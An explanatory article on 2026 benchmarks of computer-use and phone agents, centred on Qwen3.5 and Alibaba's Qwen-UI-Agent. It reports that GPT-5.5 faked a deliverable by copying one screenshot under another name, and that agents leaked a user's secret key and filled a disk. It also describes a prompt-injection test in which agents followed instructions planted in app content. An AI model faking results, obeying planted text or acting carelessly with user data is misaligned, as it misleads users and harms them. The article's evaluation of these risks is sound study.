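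Adding sound raised Omni's Video-MME score from 81.9 to 83.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.0 with sound. Subtitles had raised the February model's score by 3.8 points, about twice as much. For a recording that is mostly speech, a model that can't process sound may do as well as Omni if it has a good transcript. Omni has a clearer advantage when the answer depends on sounds that a transcript leaves out. The Qwen team reports no test on two-hour videos with sound.

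## April to November 2026: harder tests of agents that use computers

In February, Qwen3.5's score of 62.2 per cent on OSWorld-Verified was competitive. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5 per cent, well above the estimated human score of about 72, yet agents still failed at most longer office jobs. This is partly because OSWorld's original tasks take a person a median of about two minutes and involve an average of only 1.35 applications, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) by XLANG Lab, which runs the test. Other researchers found that an agent can do most of the original tasks without seeing the screen, and that the scoring scripts sometimes mark correct solutions as wrong.

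### OSWorld without a screen

In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OSWorld in June with two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The other received no images and could only type commands, run code and control the browser through a programming interface. To rename a spreadsheet tab, for instance, it could write code that changes the name inside the file. Both agents had the same virtual machine, the same tasks and, apart from the description of their tools, the same instructions.

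The researchers replaced OSWorld's scoring scripts, because some of these look for a particular state of the interface that a command-line agent would never produce. A second copy of GPT-5.5 acted as judge. It had the original scoring criteria, the agent's record of actions and read-only access to the machine, and it passed any method that achieved what the user wanted. People then reviewed its verdicts. These are some of the results:

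| Tasks | Command line, passed | Screenshots, passed | Command line, steps | Screenshots, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.1% | 77.3% | 14.3 | 29.0 |
| Spreadsheets | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Photo editing | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| Word processing | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |

The two agents scored about the same overall, since the gap of 1.8 points is only about six tasks. The command-line agent led by just four tasks out of 26 in photo editing, though any lead there is surprising because the work sounds visual. The clearest difference is that the command-line agent needed about half as many steps.

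A high OSWorld score is therefore weak evidence of visual skill, because much of what the test measures is knowledge of how programs and files work. Qwen3.5 may still have needed vision to score 62.2 per cent, since an agent that can only click has to find the buttons. But an agent with a mouse and keyboard can also open a terminal and type commands, and Alibaba hasn't published which actions it allowed or how often Qwen3.5 used a terminal. The experiment also tested only GPT-5.5, and Qwen3.5 might do better or worse without a screen.

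The result is a reason to try the command line first when automating work on files and settings. Operating by sight is still useful for phone apps and for programs that can't be controlled any other way.

### Tasks that need both

Li and colleagues then built 114 tasks that require both the screen and the command line. In one, the agent has to notice a burst of server errors on a dashboard, correct a configuration file and check the dashboard again. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1 per cent of the tasks with both tools, 1.8 per cent with the screen alone and 3.5 per cent with the command line alone.

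Qwen3.5-397B-A17B passed only one task, or 0.9 per cent. A pass requires at least 0.8 points out of 1. Its average score was 0.318, almost the same as that of GPT-5.2-Codex, which passed 6.1 per cent. Qwen3.5 evidently made some progress on many tasks but almost never completed one.

Qwen3.5 might have done better in a different program. The researchers ran it only in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, and the choice of program made a large difference to other models' results. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, passed 41.2 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's own Claude Code and 13.2 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. Even if a different program tripled Qwen3.5's result, the model would still fail 97 per cent of the tasks.

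### Wrong verdicts

A benchmark can also score an agent's work incorrectly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots of every run. Two groups of people then reviewed all the runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of the rest.

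They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3 per cent, were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task and the scoring script rejected its solution. In the other 7, the task was broken and no agent could have passed. Five further runs were unclear. The share was slightly higher for OSWorld, at 10 of 57 runs. One OSWorld task required the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. In another benchmark, a search for a restaurant ended at a human-verification page.

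The size of the problem is uncertain. On the 104 runs that all four sets of reviewers judged, their estimates of the error rate ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 per cent, and those runs were harder to judge than average.

All these errors made agents look worse than they were, because the researchers sampled only failures. In the OSWorld sample, scripts wrongly rejected 8 out of 57 failed runs. If they wrongly rejected the same share of Qwen3.5's failed runs, its score of 62.2 would rise by about five points. That estimate is at the upper end, because it ignores any tasks that Qwen3.5 was wrongly marked as passing.

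Agents also pass some tasks they should have failed. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 passed 53.5 per cent of the WeaveBench tasks when the judge looked only at the finished files, but 33.3 per cent when the judge could also see how the agent had produced them. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to supply screenshots of a circuit board from two angles, and it saved a copy of the first picture under the second name. WeaveBench requires more deliverables than OSWorld does, which gives an agent more to fake, so this 20-point drop is not a reliable correction for OSWorld scores. Still, because undeserved passes occur, Qwen3.5's score could be too high or too low overall.

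Dong and colleagues also sorted the 122 genuine failures by their earliest decisive cause. Failing to check results or react to feedback caused 39.3 per cent, and poor planning caused 35.2 per cent. Badly executed actions, including clicks in the wrong place, caused only 13.9 per cent. The most common single fault was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". None of the runs is known to be Qwen3.5's, but the pattern fits the earlier comparison of its grounding and desktop scores, which also suggested that planning and recovery were its main limits.

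### Qwen3.5 on office work

In August, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent published *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a family of computer-use agents and a new benchmark, OSWorkerBench. The benchmark has 100 office tasks in fields such as sales, finance and human resources. The tasks cover 41 applications, and all but one task involve at least two. In 67 tasks, the agent has to remember something it read or decided earlier, such as an amount in an e-mail that it must enter in a report many steps later.

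The benchmark has two main measures. Strict success requires every part of the task to be right. The progress score gives partial credit,

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the score for checkpoint *i*, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose that updating a customer record has weight 3, and that notifying a colleague and adding a calendar entry have weight 1 each. An agent that only updates the record gets 60 per cent for progress and nothing for strict success.

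Qwen3.5-9B scored 18.11 for progress, but its strict success rate was 5.05 per cent. The table compares it with two agents that other developers built by training it further on computer use. Alibaba itself reported Qwen3.5-9B's OSWorld-Verified score, and the other figures are from *UI-Mate*. WindowsAgentArena is an older test on Windows.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena | OSWorkerBench, progress | OSWorkerBench, strict |
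|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8 | 37.5 | 18.11 | 5.05 |
| ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7 | 38.1 | 38.27 | 16.33 |
| UI-Mate-9B | 66.2 | 61.7 | 66.55 | 34.00 |

ScaleCUA and UI-Mate are nearly level on OSWorld-Verified, but UI-Mate completes twice as many of the office tasks. Some advantage is to be expected there, because Tencent built both UI-Mate and the office benchmark and weighted UI-Mate's training data towards office work. The gap is just as clear on WindowsAgentArena, which is a fairer comparison. ScaleCUA's training added about 27 points on OSWorld-Verified but less than one point on WindowsAgentArena, so a good OSWorld score can evidently come from skills that don't carry over to another operating system.

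### Other independent results

Four papers from October give scores for Qwen3.5 models before and after further training. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) trains the 35B-A3B on screens simulated by an image generator. *OS-Wizard* (2026) trains the 27B mainly on specialised software and tests it on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific programs. *SoftwareGym* (2026) trains the 9B in artificial applications, and *CUA-Lite* (2026) trains the 4B on successful runs by GPT-5.5.

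| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B | OSWorld | 33.0 | 40.8 |
| 35B-A3B | OSWorld, tasks with several applications | 12.0 | 20.9 |
| 35B-A3B | WindowsAgentArena | 19.4 | 27.9 |
| 27B | ScienceBoard | 5.9 | 64.1 |
| 9B | SoftwareGym's 12 applications, first run | 15.8 | 35.0 |
| 4B | OSWorld, 332 tasks | 22.6 | 44.8 |
| 4B | Browser tasks | 4.4 | 60.0 |

The most impressive gain was on ScienceBoard, where the trained 27B model passed the reported human score of 59.8. The same training raised its score on general desktop tasks only from 39.1 to 42.9. Qwen3.5 seems to be a good starting point for an agent that works in particular programs, and a company that wants to automate work in a few programs may gain more from such training than from switching to a larger model.

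Alibaba reports OSWorld-Verified scores of 54.5 for the 35B-A3B and 35.6 for the 4B, but both models scored far lower when others tested them, as the "before" column shows. Part of the 4B's shortfall arises because *CUA-Lite* leaves out 29 impossible tasks, but even if the 4B had passed all of them, its score would have been only about 29 per cent.

Differences in set-up probably explain much of the rest. The CUA-Lite researchers used Qwen's official harness but gave the model only the latest screenshot, along with a full text history. On WindowsAgentArena, the 9B scored 37.5 in Tencent's tests, while the larger 35B-A3B scored 19.4 in *AutoGUIWorld*. The larger model is better on all of Alibaba's agent tests, so it is unlikely to be only half as good on Windows. Teams that publish a training method also have much less reason than Alibaba to find the best settings for the original model. Until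 the harness is well tuned, a developer who downloads Qwen3.5 should expect scores between Alibaba's and those of outside teams.

### Hours of work instead of minutes

XLANG Lab responded to the doubts about OSWorld by releasing OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 workflows, in June. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per workflow, and Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps. In an expense claim, for example, the agent reads the company's rules, collects receipts from e-mail, matches them to bank charges and fills in an old-fashioned web form. A new e-mail can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If evidence is missing, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is played by another AI model.

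The best agent in June, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the workflows and scored 54.8 per cent with partial credit. The test did not include Qwen3.5, but a later Alibaba model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, completed 2.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 per cent of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

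Tasks also become harder when they involve several applications, even if they need no more actions. In April, *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks within one application to tasks across several, using sets that both needed about 11 actions. Agents completed 46.2 per cent of the first set and 14.3 per cent of the second. They seem to lose information when they switch programs, even on a short task. The study did not test Qwen3.5, but it did test Qwen3-VL-Plus, which completed less than 1 per cent of all the tasks from screenshots alone.

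The June scores for the leading models were soon outdated. In September, *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 76.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0. This figure includes partial credit, and the comparable June score is 54.8 per cent. The tasks are not quite the same, but the improvement is still large. Completing a workflow is also no longer slow, since Astra averaged about 21 minutes per task at that setting.

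By November, the best agents were close to people on another demanding test, *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), which has 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5 per cent and people 77.3 per cent. Three leading models beat people on Linux, the system OSWorld uses, but the best results on iOS and macOS were more than 25 points below the human score. Small models remained far behind, and the 27B and 9B versions of Qwen 3.8 completed almost none of the tasks. Shen and colleagues did not test Qwen3.5's small models, which are three versions older and would probably struggle too.

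### How small errors add up

In one failure that Li and colleagues describe, a minor misreading ruined the task. GPT-5.4 had to convert a document and check how it looked in LibreOffice. It corrected the file from the command line, then opened the document in LibreOffice, which was still displaying an earlier version from its memory. The agent took the old text as proof that its correction had failed, so it repeated the procedure and overwrote the good file with an outdated one. It scored 0.21 out of 1.

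Every action was reasonable given the agent's assumptions. One wrong inference caused the harm, and reloading the document would have exposed the error. An agent has few chances to make this kind of mistake in a two-minute task but hundreds in a long one.

The same rough calculation as before, extended from 14 steps to 50, gives a sense of the effect. It treats any error as fatal and assumes that errors at different steps are equally likely and independent of one another. With 99 and 97 per cent reliability per step, the chances of success are

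$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.97^{50} \approx 0.218$$

A difference of two percentage points in reliability per step would be hard to notice in a demonstration, but it separates an agent that usually succeeds from one that usually fails. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step would complete a 318-step task only 4 per cent of the time. At its estimated error rate of 3.3 per cent per step, the Qwen3.5 flagship would complete a 50-step task about 18 per cent of the time.

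The assumption of independence is doubtful, because errors cluster in difficult tasks. An agent that never errs on half of its tasks and is 94 per cent reliable per step on the other half again averages 97 per cent, but it completes about 52 per cent of its 50-step tasks, not the 22 per cent given by the formula. The formula can therefore give too low a figure for a varied set of tasks, and the 18 per cent for Qwen3.5 is only a rough guide.

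Recovering from errors affects the result just as much. An agent that errs at 3 per cent of its steps but repairs two thirds of those errors in time has a fatal error rate of 1 per cent per step, which brings its success rate back to 60.5 per cent. XLANG Lab found that the agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovery and repair, so they could improve a lot even without making fewer errors.

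### Misleading text on the screen

An agent that reads the screen also reads text written by other people, such as messages and product reviews. That text can contain an instruction aimed at the agent, which the agent may treat as part of the user's request. *MobileWorldSafety* (August 2026) tests this by planting instructions in the contents of Android apps and giving agents ordinary tasks in those apps. It measures how often each agent follows the planted instruction and how often it safely completes the user's task.

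Qwen3.5-397B-A17B followed the planted instructions in 51.6 per cent of cases and completed 46.8 per cent of the users' tasks. Across all the agents, the rate of following planted instructions ranged from 40.4 per cent to 66.9 per cent, the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than Qwen3.5, at 47.5 per cent. Qwen3.5 completed the most tasks of the general-purpose models, so a lack of ability does not explain why it followed the planted instructions. The specialised phone agents followed them least often, but more of their runs broke down, which may have kept them from acting on the instructions.

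These rates apply to screens where someone has planted an instruction, so they don't show how often an agent would go wrong in everyday use. They are still high enough that Qwen3.5 shouldn't handle messages or payments unsupervised.

Agents can also do damage without outside interference. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent uploaded a project to a shared server, including a secret access key the user had left in one of the files. Another noticed that the disk had about 398 megabytes free but downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled it. XLANG Lab's analysis covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but no Qwen model.

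Nobody seems to have published a test of how Qwen3.5 agents respond when the user openly asks for something harmful. Tests of refusals in ordinary chat would be a poor substitute, because an agent receives such a request as a series of small steps, most of which look harmless on their own.

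## July to December 2026: a specialised Qwen agent, and Qwen on phones

Several outside teams made Qwen3.5 models much better at operating a few programs by training them further. An Alibaba team did this on a far larger scale, across phones, desktops and websites, to build Qwen-UI-Agent. Zhou, Tong and colleagues (2026) described the agent in July in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, and Alibaba announced it on 20 August.

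The agent comes in three sizes, 27B, 35B-A3B and 4B, and most of the published results are for the 27B. The team never names its base model, but it was almost certainly Qwen3.5-27B. The team says it compares the 27B agent with its base model on general tests, and Qwen3.5-27B is the only model in that comparison that could be the base. The other two sizes also match Qwen3.5 models. Qwen-UI-Agent is therefore good evidence of what February's Qwen3.5 family can do after specialised training.

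### Commands and batches

A general model usually operates a computer one action at a time, taking a new screenshot and reasoning again after each one. Renaming 40 photographs by date this way can take more than a hundred steps, and any of them may go wrong.

Qwen-UI-Agent can also run commands in bash, the usual command-line program on Linux. The harness runs each command without opening a terminal window and returns the output or error message with the next screenshot. The agent could rename all the photographs with one command and then look at the folder to check the result. Commands made up 40.7 per cent of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, the test with hours-long workflows.

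One task shows how the two methods can work together. The agent had to score 100 points in a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti, and it scored 156. The obstacles kept moving while the agent was thinking, so it could not choose each jump itself. Instead, it wrote a small program that detected dark shapes on the screen and pressed the jump key. When the game switched to night and the colours inverted, the agent noticed the change in the screenshots and rewrote the program to detect anything that differed from the background.

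The agent can also write several actions in one turn. In one run, it filled in an e-mail with a sequence of 21 actions and stopped when the window for choosing an attachment opened, because it could not predict what that window would contain. On OSWorld-Verified, 39.6 per cent of actions came in batches, with an average of 3.1 actions per batch. A hundred actions therefore take about

$$60.4 + \frac{39.6}{3.1} \approx 73$$

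turns, which saves roughly a quarter of the model calls. The drawback is that the model doesn't look at the screen between the actions in a batch, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. The team doesn't report how often this happens.

### Training on real phones

Developers mostly train phone agents on simulated Android systems, which they can reset at will. Real apps are messier. To find out what goes wrong on them, Zhou and colleagues reviewed every failed run by Qwen 3.7 Plus, a general model that Alibaba released in May, on two tests with physical phones:

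| Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misreading the screen, such as taking a grey hint for typed text | 24.7% |
| Not finding a function buried deep in an app | 19.5% |
| Advertisements, paywalls, CAPTCHAs or blank pages | 18.2% |
| Repeating actions that have no effect | 14.3% |
| Overshooting on scroll wheels, sliders and date pickers | 9.1% |
| Forgetting which parts of the task are finished | 6.5% |
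| Other | 7.7% |

The team attributes most of these failures to a lack of practice on real phones. This explanation is convincing for pop-ups and date pickers, which simulators often leave out or simplify, but less so for repeated actions, because Dong and colleagues found that these were also the most common single fault on benchmarks for computer-use agents.

To address this, the team used more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps to gather examples, run reinforcement learning and test the agent. Scheduling software gives each task to a working phone with the right app and account, and moves the task if the phone fails. Virtual screens let one phone run several apps at once, which raised the number of training runs about 20-fold. An AI judge then reviews each run and separates the agent's mistakes from faults such as a lost network connection, so that training doesn't penalise the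 agent for those faults.

### Merging specialists into one model

Skills learned on one kind of device don't automatically carry over to another, and a model that trains mainly on phones may get worse at desktop work. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate expert for each kind of environment, mixing in some material from the other environments, and then merged the experts into a single model. Each expert is a complete model, unlike the small sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts design.

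The simplest way to merge models is to average their parameters. If a parameter is 0.2 in the phone expert and 0.4 in the desktop expert, it becomes 0.3 in the merged model. This can work when the experts have the same starting point, because their parameters still play similar roles. The team doesn't specify which merging formula it used.

Specialised training can also damage a model's general abilities. To prevent this, the team mixed in questions that the starting model had answered correctly, on mathematics, coding and other subjects. Questions that it had failed were much less useful. On seven general tests, the finished agent stayed within about a point of Qwen3.5-27B. It gained 9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of command-line tasks, but lost 4.3 on QwenClawBench, a test of general-purpose agents.

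### Rewarding single actions

Learning from successful runs teaches a model what to do but doesn't directly discourage particular mistakes. Zhou and colleagues identified six that kept coming back:

- choosing the wrong one of two similar buttons;
- misreading an order, such as "the second newest";
- handling too few or too many items;
- stopping before the final "Save" or "Send";
- repeating actions without progress;
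- neglecting rare but necessary actions, such as a long press or a question to the user.

They collected situations in which these errors occur and gave the model a reward for each action it chose:

$$r_t = F_t\left(w_{\text{type}}C_t + w_{\text{arg}}C_tQ_t - \lambda_{\text{sens}}S_t - \lambda_{\text{rep}}L_t\right)$$

*F* is 1 if the software can read the action and 0 if it can't. *C* measures whether the type of action is right, and *Q* measures the quality of its details, such as how close a tap is to its target. *S* marks a wrong action in a sensitive situation, and *L* marks a repetition. The *w* and λ terms set how much each part counts.

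The team doesn't give the weights, so the ones in this example are made up. Suppose the two *w* weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty for repetition is 0.3 and the penalty for a sensitive mistake is 1. If the right action is to tap "Send" and the model's tap is a little off, with *Q* at 0.5, the reward is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the tap also repeats an earlier one, the reward drops to 0.4. If the model taps "Pay" when it should have asked the user, the reward is −1.

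This training improved results on all five error types for which the team reports separate tests. The largest gain was on repeated actions, from 72.9 to 82.4 per cent, and the smallest was on ordering, from 76.6 to 80.4. The model wrote 21.3 per cent less reasoning but took 8.4 per cent more steps.

### Rewarding whole runs

An action can look right at first and still lead to a dead end 50 steps later, so in the last stage of training the team rewarded complete runs, some longer than 100 steps. As in the training of Qwen-CUA, the method compares several attempts at the same task, but here a script scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The team built about 10,000 tasks that could be scored this way and could run up to 10,000 simulated environments at once.

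Qwen-CUA's developers had removed tasks that the model always failed. Zhou and colleagues instead kept them in a reserve, let the model try them occasionally, and moved a task into full training once an attempt succeeded. This let the model learn from hard tasks as soon as it could sometimes solve them.

After this stage, the agent checked its work more often. It changed something with a command and then inspected the result on the screen in 52.4 per cent of runs, up from 40.2 per cent. In one task, the earlier version used a script to confirm that a document contained a chart, then stopped, although the chart had no data. The later version reopened the file, found that a leftover copy of the program would overwrite the chart, closed that copy and checked again. This change is useful because failing to check results was the leading cause of failure in the runs that Dong and colleagues examined.

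The report includes no experiment that removes only the real phones or only the merging, so it is unclear how much either contributed to the final scores.

### The results

These are the percentages for the 27B agent, for Qwen 3.7 Plus and for the best other model in each comparison:

| Test | Qwen-UI-Agent | Qwen 3.7 Plus | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld | 82.1 | 62.3 | 73.2 (Seed 2.1 Pro) |
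| MobileWorld-Real | 92.2 | 72.7 | 88.7 (Seed 2.1 Pro) |
| AndroidDaily | 97.5 | 79.8 | 95.2 (Seed 2.1 Pro) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 79.5 | 73.3 | 83.4 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | 13.9 | 2.8 | 20.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 40.0 | 21.5 | 54.8 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| WebArena | 73.6 | 59.0 | 71.9 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Qwen-UI-Agent beat the general model Qwen 3.7 Plus on every test, although Zhou and colleagues list the general model at 397 billion parameters, almost 15 times as many as the agent has. The agent's advantage was largest on long jobs, where it completed 15 of the 108 workflows in OSWorld 2.0 and the general model completed 3. Even so, the agent's success rate on these workflows was only about 14 per cent, compared with nearly 80 per cent on the short desktop tasks.

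For the MobileWorld result, the agent had to complete 117 tasks on a simulated phone, working from the screen alone and taking at most 50 steps per task. With 100 steps, its score rose to 85.5. Several members of the team also created MobileWorld, and the team built its simulated training phones from MobileWorld's Android system and apps. Qwen-UI-Agent had therefore practised in the test's environment, which probably gave it an advantage over general models.

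On OSWorld-Verified, the agent scored 23.3 points higher than the 56.2 that Qwen reports for Qwen3.5-27B. Some of that gain may come from using the command line, because Li and colleagues had already shown that an agent can do most OSWorld tasks without seeing the screen. The agent's second place means little, since three other models were within four tasks of it. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in July, but newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may well have passed it since.

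WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, is a better test of operating by sight because the agent works from screenshots and uses ordinary browser actions. In the team's own set-up, after the team had corrected faulty answers and scoring scripts, the agent scored 14.6 points higher than Qwen 3.7 Plus and 4.6 points below the reported human score of 78.2.

The report's scores may also explain why smaller Qwen3.5 models beat the flagship on ScreenSpot-Pro. It lists two scores for each model, with and without zooming in on part of the screenshot. The 27B scores 70.3 with zoom and 68.4 without, and the 35B-A3B scores 68.6 and 64.5. The scores with zoom match those Alibaba had published for these models, so Alibaba probably tested them with zoom. If it tested the flagship without zoom, the flagship's 65.6 would be ahead of the 35B-A3B's score without zoom and less than three points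 behind the 27B's.

### A test on real phones, with an AI judge

MobileWorld-Real has 409 tasks in 104 apps. Most are everyday tasks in the Chinese app market, such as shopping, finding a restaurant or changing a setting. People wrote the tasks, and the agents carried them out on physical phones with live accounts. The team that trained Qwen-UI-Agent also built this test, chose the apps and designed the judge. The team kept the tasks and the recorded runs out of training, but the agent had practised on the same collection of phones.

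A script can't check the result because real apps don't expose their internal data. Five AI judges therefore review the complete run, with every action next to its screenshot, and vote "pass", "failed" or "environment error". The success rate excludes environment errors.

Zhou and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of human experts and found that they matched on 618 of 666 runs, or 92.8 per cent. Agreement was highest when the judges passed a run, at 96.2 per cent, and lowest when they attributed a failure to the environment, at 76.0 per cent.

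The errors in the two directions almost cancelled out. The judges passed 473 of these runs and excluded 25, while the experts passed 471 and excluded 29. The success rates are therefore

$$\frac{473}{666-25} \approx 73.8\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{471}{666-29} \approx 73.9\%$$

This suggests that the judges are neither too generous nor too strict on average. They could still favour one agent over another, and the team doesn't break the comparison down by agent. The lead of 19.5 points over Qwen 3.7 Plus is too large for such errors to explain. The lead of 3.5 points over ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro is about 14 tasks, and an outside team should repeat that comparison before anyone relies on it.

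Results on AndroidDaily, which another group created to test common tasks on real phones, support the same conclusion, but Alibaba ran the agents on this test too. Alibaba gave no score on AndroidWorld, the phone test it had used for Qwen3.5 in February, so the results cannot be compared directly with the February phone scores.

### Asking, handing over and refusing

Qwen-UI-Agent can shop and send messages, so it needs a way to check with the user before it does something they don't want. Its "ask_user" action lets it request a missing detail or get permission before a payment or another step with serious consequences. If a user asks for "the usual coffee" and the app shows two previous orders, the agent should ask which one.

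For some steps, the agent hands full control of the phone to the user, who types a password, solves a CAPTCHA or approves the payment. The agent then continues from the new screen. This way, the user doesn't have to give the agent the password.

The third safeguard is refusal. According to 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen-UI-Agent，移动端基准超越GPT 5.6与Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a Chinese news report on the August announcement, the agent turns down illegal or high-risk requests and ends the task. It also stops and explains the situation before payments, data deletion and privacy permissions. The technical report covers asking and handing over but doesn't describe how the team trained the agent to refuse.

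Alibaba has published no measurement of how well any of these safeguards work, and Zhou and colleagues leave systematic safety tests for later. The closest figure they give is an average reward for rare actions, which include asking the user. Training on single actions raised it from 71.5 to 77.9 per cent. The increase shows that the model became better at choosing such actions, but not how often it would pay for something without permission.

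A useful test would count both the sensitive steps an agent took without asking and the harmless steps at which it interrupted the user. If the test counted only the first, an agent could get a perfect score by asking before every tap, though few people would want to use it.

Asking is also an action the model has to choose, so the safeguard can fail whenever the model misjudges the situation. A harness that blocks the payment screen until the user approves would be more reliable. Commands need a similar check, because a command can delete a folder without opening a confirmation window. Planted instructions are another risk. The February flagship followed them in about half the cases in *MobileWorldSafety*, and nobody seems to have published results from the same test for Qwen-UI-Agent.

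### Acting on a notification

The team also built an experimental harness that starts tasks without an instruction from the user. Suppose the user gets a notification late in the evening that the next morning's flight is cancelled. The harness connects the cancellation with the trip and a meeting at two o'clock, looks up other flights and trains, works out which would arrive in time, and shows the user a plan. It may search and compare on its own, but it must ask before booking anything.

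To do this, the harness keeps a record of each ongoing matter, such as a trip or a purchase, and updates it as new notifications arrive. It stores the user's preferences and learns from which suggestions the user accepts or ignores. It can also move a job between devices, for example by picking out receipts on a phone and turning them into a spreadsheet on a computer.

Zhou and colleagues show example runs but don't report how often the suggestions are useful or wrong. Anyone who can message the user can trigger a notification, so strangers can easily put text in front of the agent. This makes the rule about asking before a booking even more important here than in a task the user has started.

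### Honor phones

On 22 September, Alibaba presented Qwen Intelligence, a package for phone makers that includes models adapted for phones and ready-made agents. The first partner is Honor, a Chinese phone maker. The first devices to use the package are the Magic9 series and the Honor Robot Phone, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*, an article on Alibaba's own news site. Honor planned to launch the Magic9 on 28 September.

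Alibaba and Honor are adapting Qwen's ability to understand images and operate apps to Honor's phones, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen AI Phone Solution With Honor as First Adopter*. Honor has to balance these abilities against power use, memory and delay. Alibaba supplies the models and does not plan to make phones itself.

It is unclear whether the phones use Qwen-UI-Agent, though Steven Hoi, the Alibaba vice-president who spoke about the project at the launch, is a core contributor to the agent's technical report. The 27B agent would be hard to run on a phone because, even at four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which is more than most phones can spare. A phone would have to use a smaller model or send its screenshots to a server. The 4B agent would fit more easily, but the report gives only its scores for finding elements on the screen,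 not for completing tasks.

Alibaba and Honor don't seem to have published success rates for the finished phones. The results on MobileWorld-Real suggest that a good agent can handle many everyday tasks in Chinese apps, but a phone company also has to make it fast enough. Zhou and colleagues call delay a major obstacle, because the agent usually needs a new screenshot and a new round of reasoning each turn.

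### From Qwen3.6 to Qwen4

Alibaba Cloud also updated the general models in April with Qwen3.6, which concentrated on stability and programming. The 35B-A3B version still accepts text, images and video, and NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists the same standard and extended context windows as in February, so the basic limits for long videos had not changed. The option to keep earlier reasoning was a more useful change for agents that operate apps.

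Qwen 3.7 Plus improved more clearly on desktop tasks. It scored 73.3 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, 11.1 points above the February flagship, which has the same listed size. That is about 40 more tasks completed, though some of the gain may come from different test settings. Alibaba does not seem to have published a two-hour video test for either generation.

Qwen4 changes how the model handles long inputs. On 11 November, Alibaba opened a preview of the largest model, Qwen4-Max, which accepts images and video (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window*, 2026). Alibaba fully released the model on 16 November but kept its weights closed (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

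As in Qwen3.5, three of every four layers in Qwen4-Max use Gated DeltaNet. According to 杨 (2026), in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, the fourth has switched from full attention to sparse attention, which selects relevant blocks of the earlier input and ignores the rest. For a question about a goal in a football match, the layer might select the blocks around each change of the score. Sparse attention saves a lot of computation, but the layer could miss a brief event if it selects the wrong blocks.

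On 4 December, Alibaba released a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, with open weights under an Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba again calls the model "natively multimodal" in a company notice carried by 钛媒体, *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*. The model combines linear and sparse attention, and TechNode reports a standard context window of more than a million tokens.

The larger window would help with long videos. If Qwen4 uses about as many tokens per frame as Qwen3.5, the two-hour football match from the earlier example, at two frames a second and 480 by 256 pixels, would fit without YaRN.

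Qwen lists 57 billion parameters on the model's page, not the 35 billion in the name Qwen4-35B-A3B. Most of the difference is probably in tables where the model looks up stored values for short sequences of tokens. Looking up a value takes little computation, but the tables need memory, about 44 gigabytes for 22 billion parameters at two bytes each. One day after the release, no outside test of the model on two-hour videos or on operating apps seems to have appeared.
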